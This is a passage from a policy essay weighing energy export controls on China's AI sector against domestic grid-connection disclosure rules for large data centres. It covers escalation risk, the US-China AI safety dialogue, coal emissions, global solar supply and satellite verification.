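Kyle Chan told a House committee in April 2026 that Chinese policymakers mainly want to use AI in factories, hospitals and public services, and aren't trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually defined as AI that can match people at most intellectual work. If he is right, an embargo openly aimed at Chinese AI might persuade them that they had underrated AGI and lead them to start an emergency programme to build it. The Soviet Union reacted similarly to the pipeline embargo, making turbines a national priority.

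*AI and nationalism are a deadly combination* gives the same general warning that one country's defensive measures can look like aggression to another and start an arms race. Energy is a particularly sensitive target. In *Can the U.S. and China Ease Tensions with a Clean Tech Détente?*, Busby, Goldman and Villalobos (2024) report that clean energy accounted for 40% of China's economic growth in 2023.

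Anthropic reasonably counters that China set up its big chip programmes years before the American export controls, so its government was already spending heavily and may not be able to do much more. An emergency programme would also run into the same shortage of chips. But Beijing could give its best developers a larger share of the country's compute, or put them under military control and end their contact with foreign safety researchers.

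An embargo could also damage the AI dialogue that the two governments announced in September 2026. KSAT reported that by mid-October they had made progress on AI safety and on a system for notifying each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security. Such a system could be useful whichever country is ahead in AI.

The talks can evidently survive some trade conflict, since China announced its draft export restrictions during them. China's commerce ministry said the restrictions would help keep AI under human control. Anthropic argues that talks are most likely to succeed when the United States has a large lead and therefore more influence. Energy controls would add only days or weeks to that lead, so they would put the talks at risk for very little extra influence.

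### Costs outside AI

The most certain effect of successful energy controls would be more pollution. If China went a year without installing new solar panels and burned coal instead, it would need about 115 million tonnes more coal a year until it made up the missed installations. Burning that coal would emit roughly 250 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, or about 2% of China's current emissions.

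People in other countries might run short of solar panels before China did. China exports so many that a control on quartz, for example, would probably reduce exports first. Buyers in India or Africa would then pay more for panels, while Chinese data centres would be unaffected.

Busby and colleagues consider a scenario in which the conflict escalates until China makes clean-energy equipment only for itself. They estimate that by 2035 other countries would need nearly five times their 2023 solar manufacturing capacity and more than 21 times their battery capacity to stay on course for net-zero emissions.

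A real power shortage would be worse for ordinary people in China. Some households lost power for days in the 2021 shortage, and in another one, many people with no connection to AI would probably suffer before developers did.

### Energy rules at home

Governments can also use electricity to regulate AI in their own countries. Before connecting a very large data centre to the grid, a regulator could ask who owns it, who its main customers are and whether they will train frontier models there. Independent auditors could check the answers. The regulator could also require a tested way to cut the power in an emergency, and new reports whenever the site expanded or its use changed.

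Some governments already attach similar conditions to data centres, though for purposes other than AI safety. In Canada, the provincial power company Hydro-Québec has a separate tariff for cryptocurrency mining, so it has to know what its customers' computers are doing. Singapore makes data-centre developers apply for a limited amount of new capacity. The European Union requires data centres above 500 kW to report their energy and water use each year.

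An American connection rule could cover far more of the world's AI than an energy control on China. The United States hosted around 75% of the world's high-performance AI compute in 2025, according to Phillips-Robins and colleagues. The rule also wouldn't affect homes or factories. Regulators could offer developers a faster connection in exchange for answering questions. Many would gladly accept, because in the same model a three-month delay costs the owner of a 100 MW site $178 million. Phillips-Robins and colleagues suggest a similar bargain for clean energy and investment in the grid.

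Developers could avoid such rules by generating their own power, splitting a project into smaller sites or building abroad. Some already use private gas plants, so a rule that covered only grid connections would push more of them off the grid. Grid companies know little about AI, so they would need a specialist agency to judge the answers. Disclosure alone wouldn't slow AI. To do that, a government would have to refuse or delay some connections, and critics would object that it was helping China.

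Both countries could answer that objection by adopting similar rules. Each could check some of the other's reports by satellite, since large data centres and their power equipment are hard to hide. These checks would be rough. In Cottier and Bye's satellite study of Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia, the upper estimate of the site's compute was about four times the lower one. Checks this rough could reveal a huge undeclared data centre, but not what its computers were doing.
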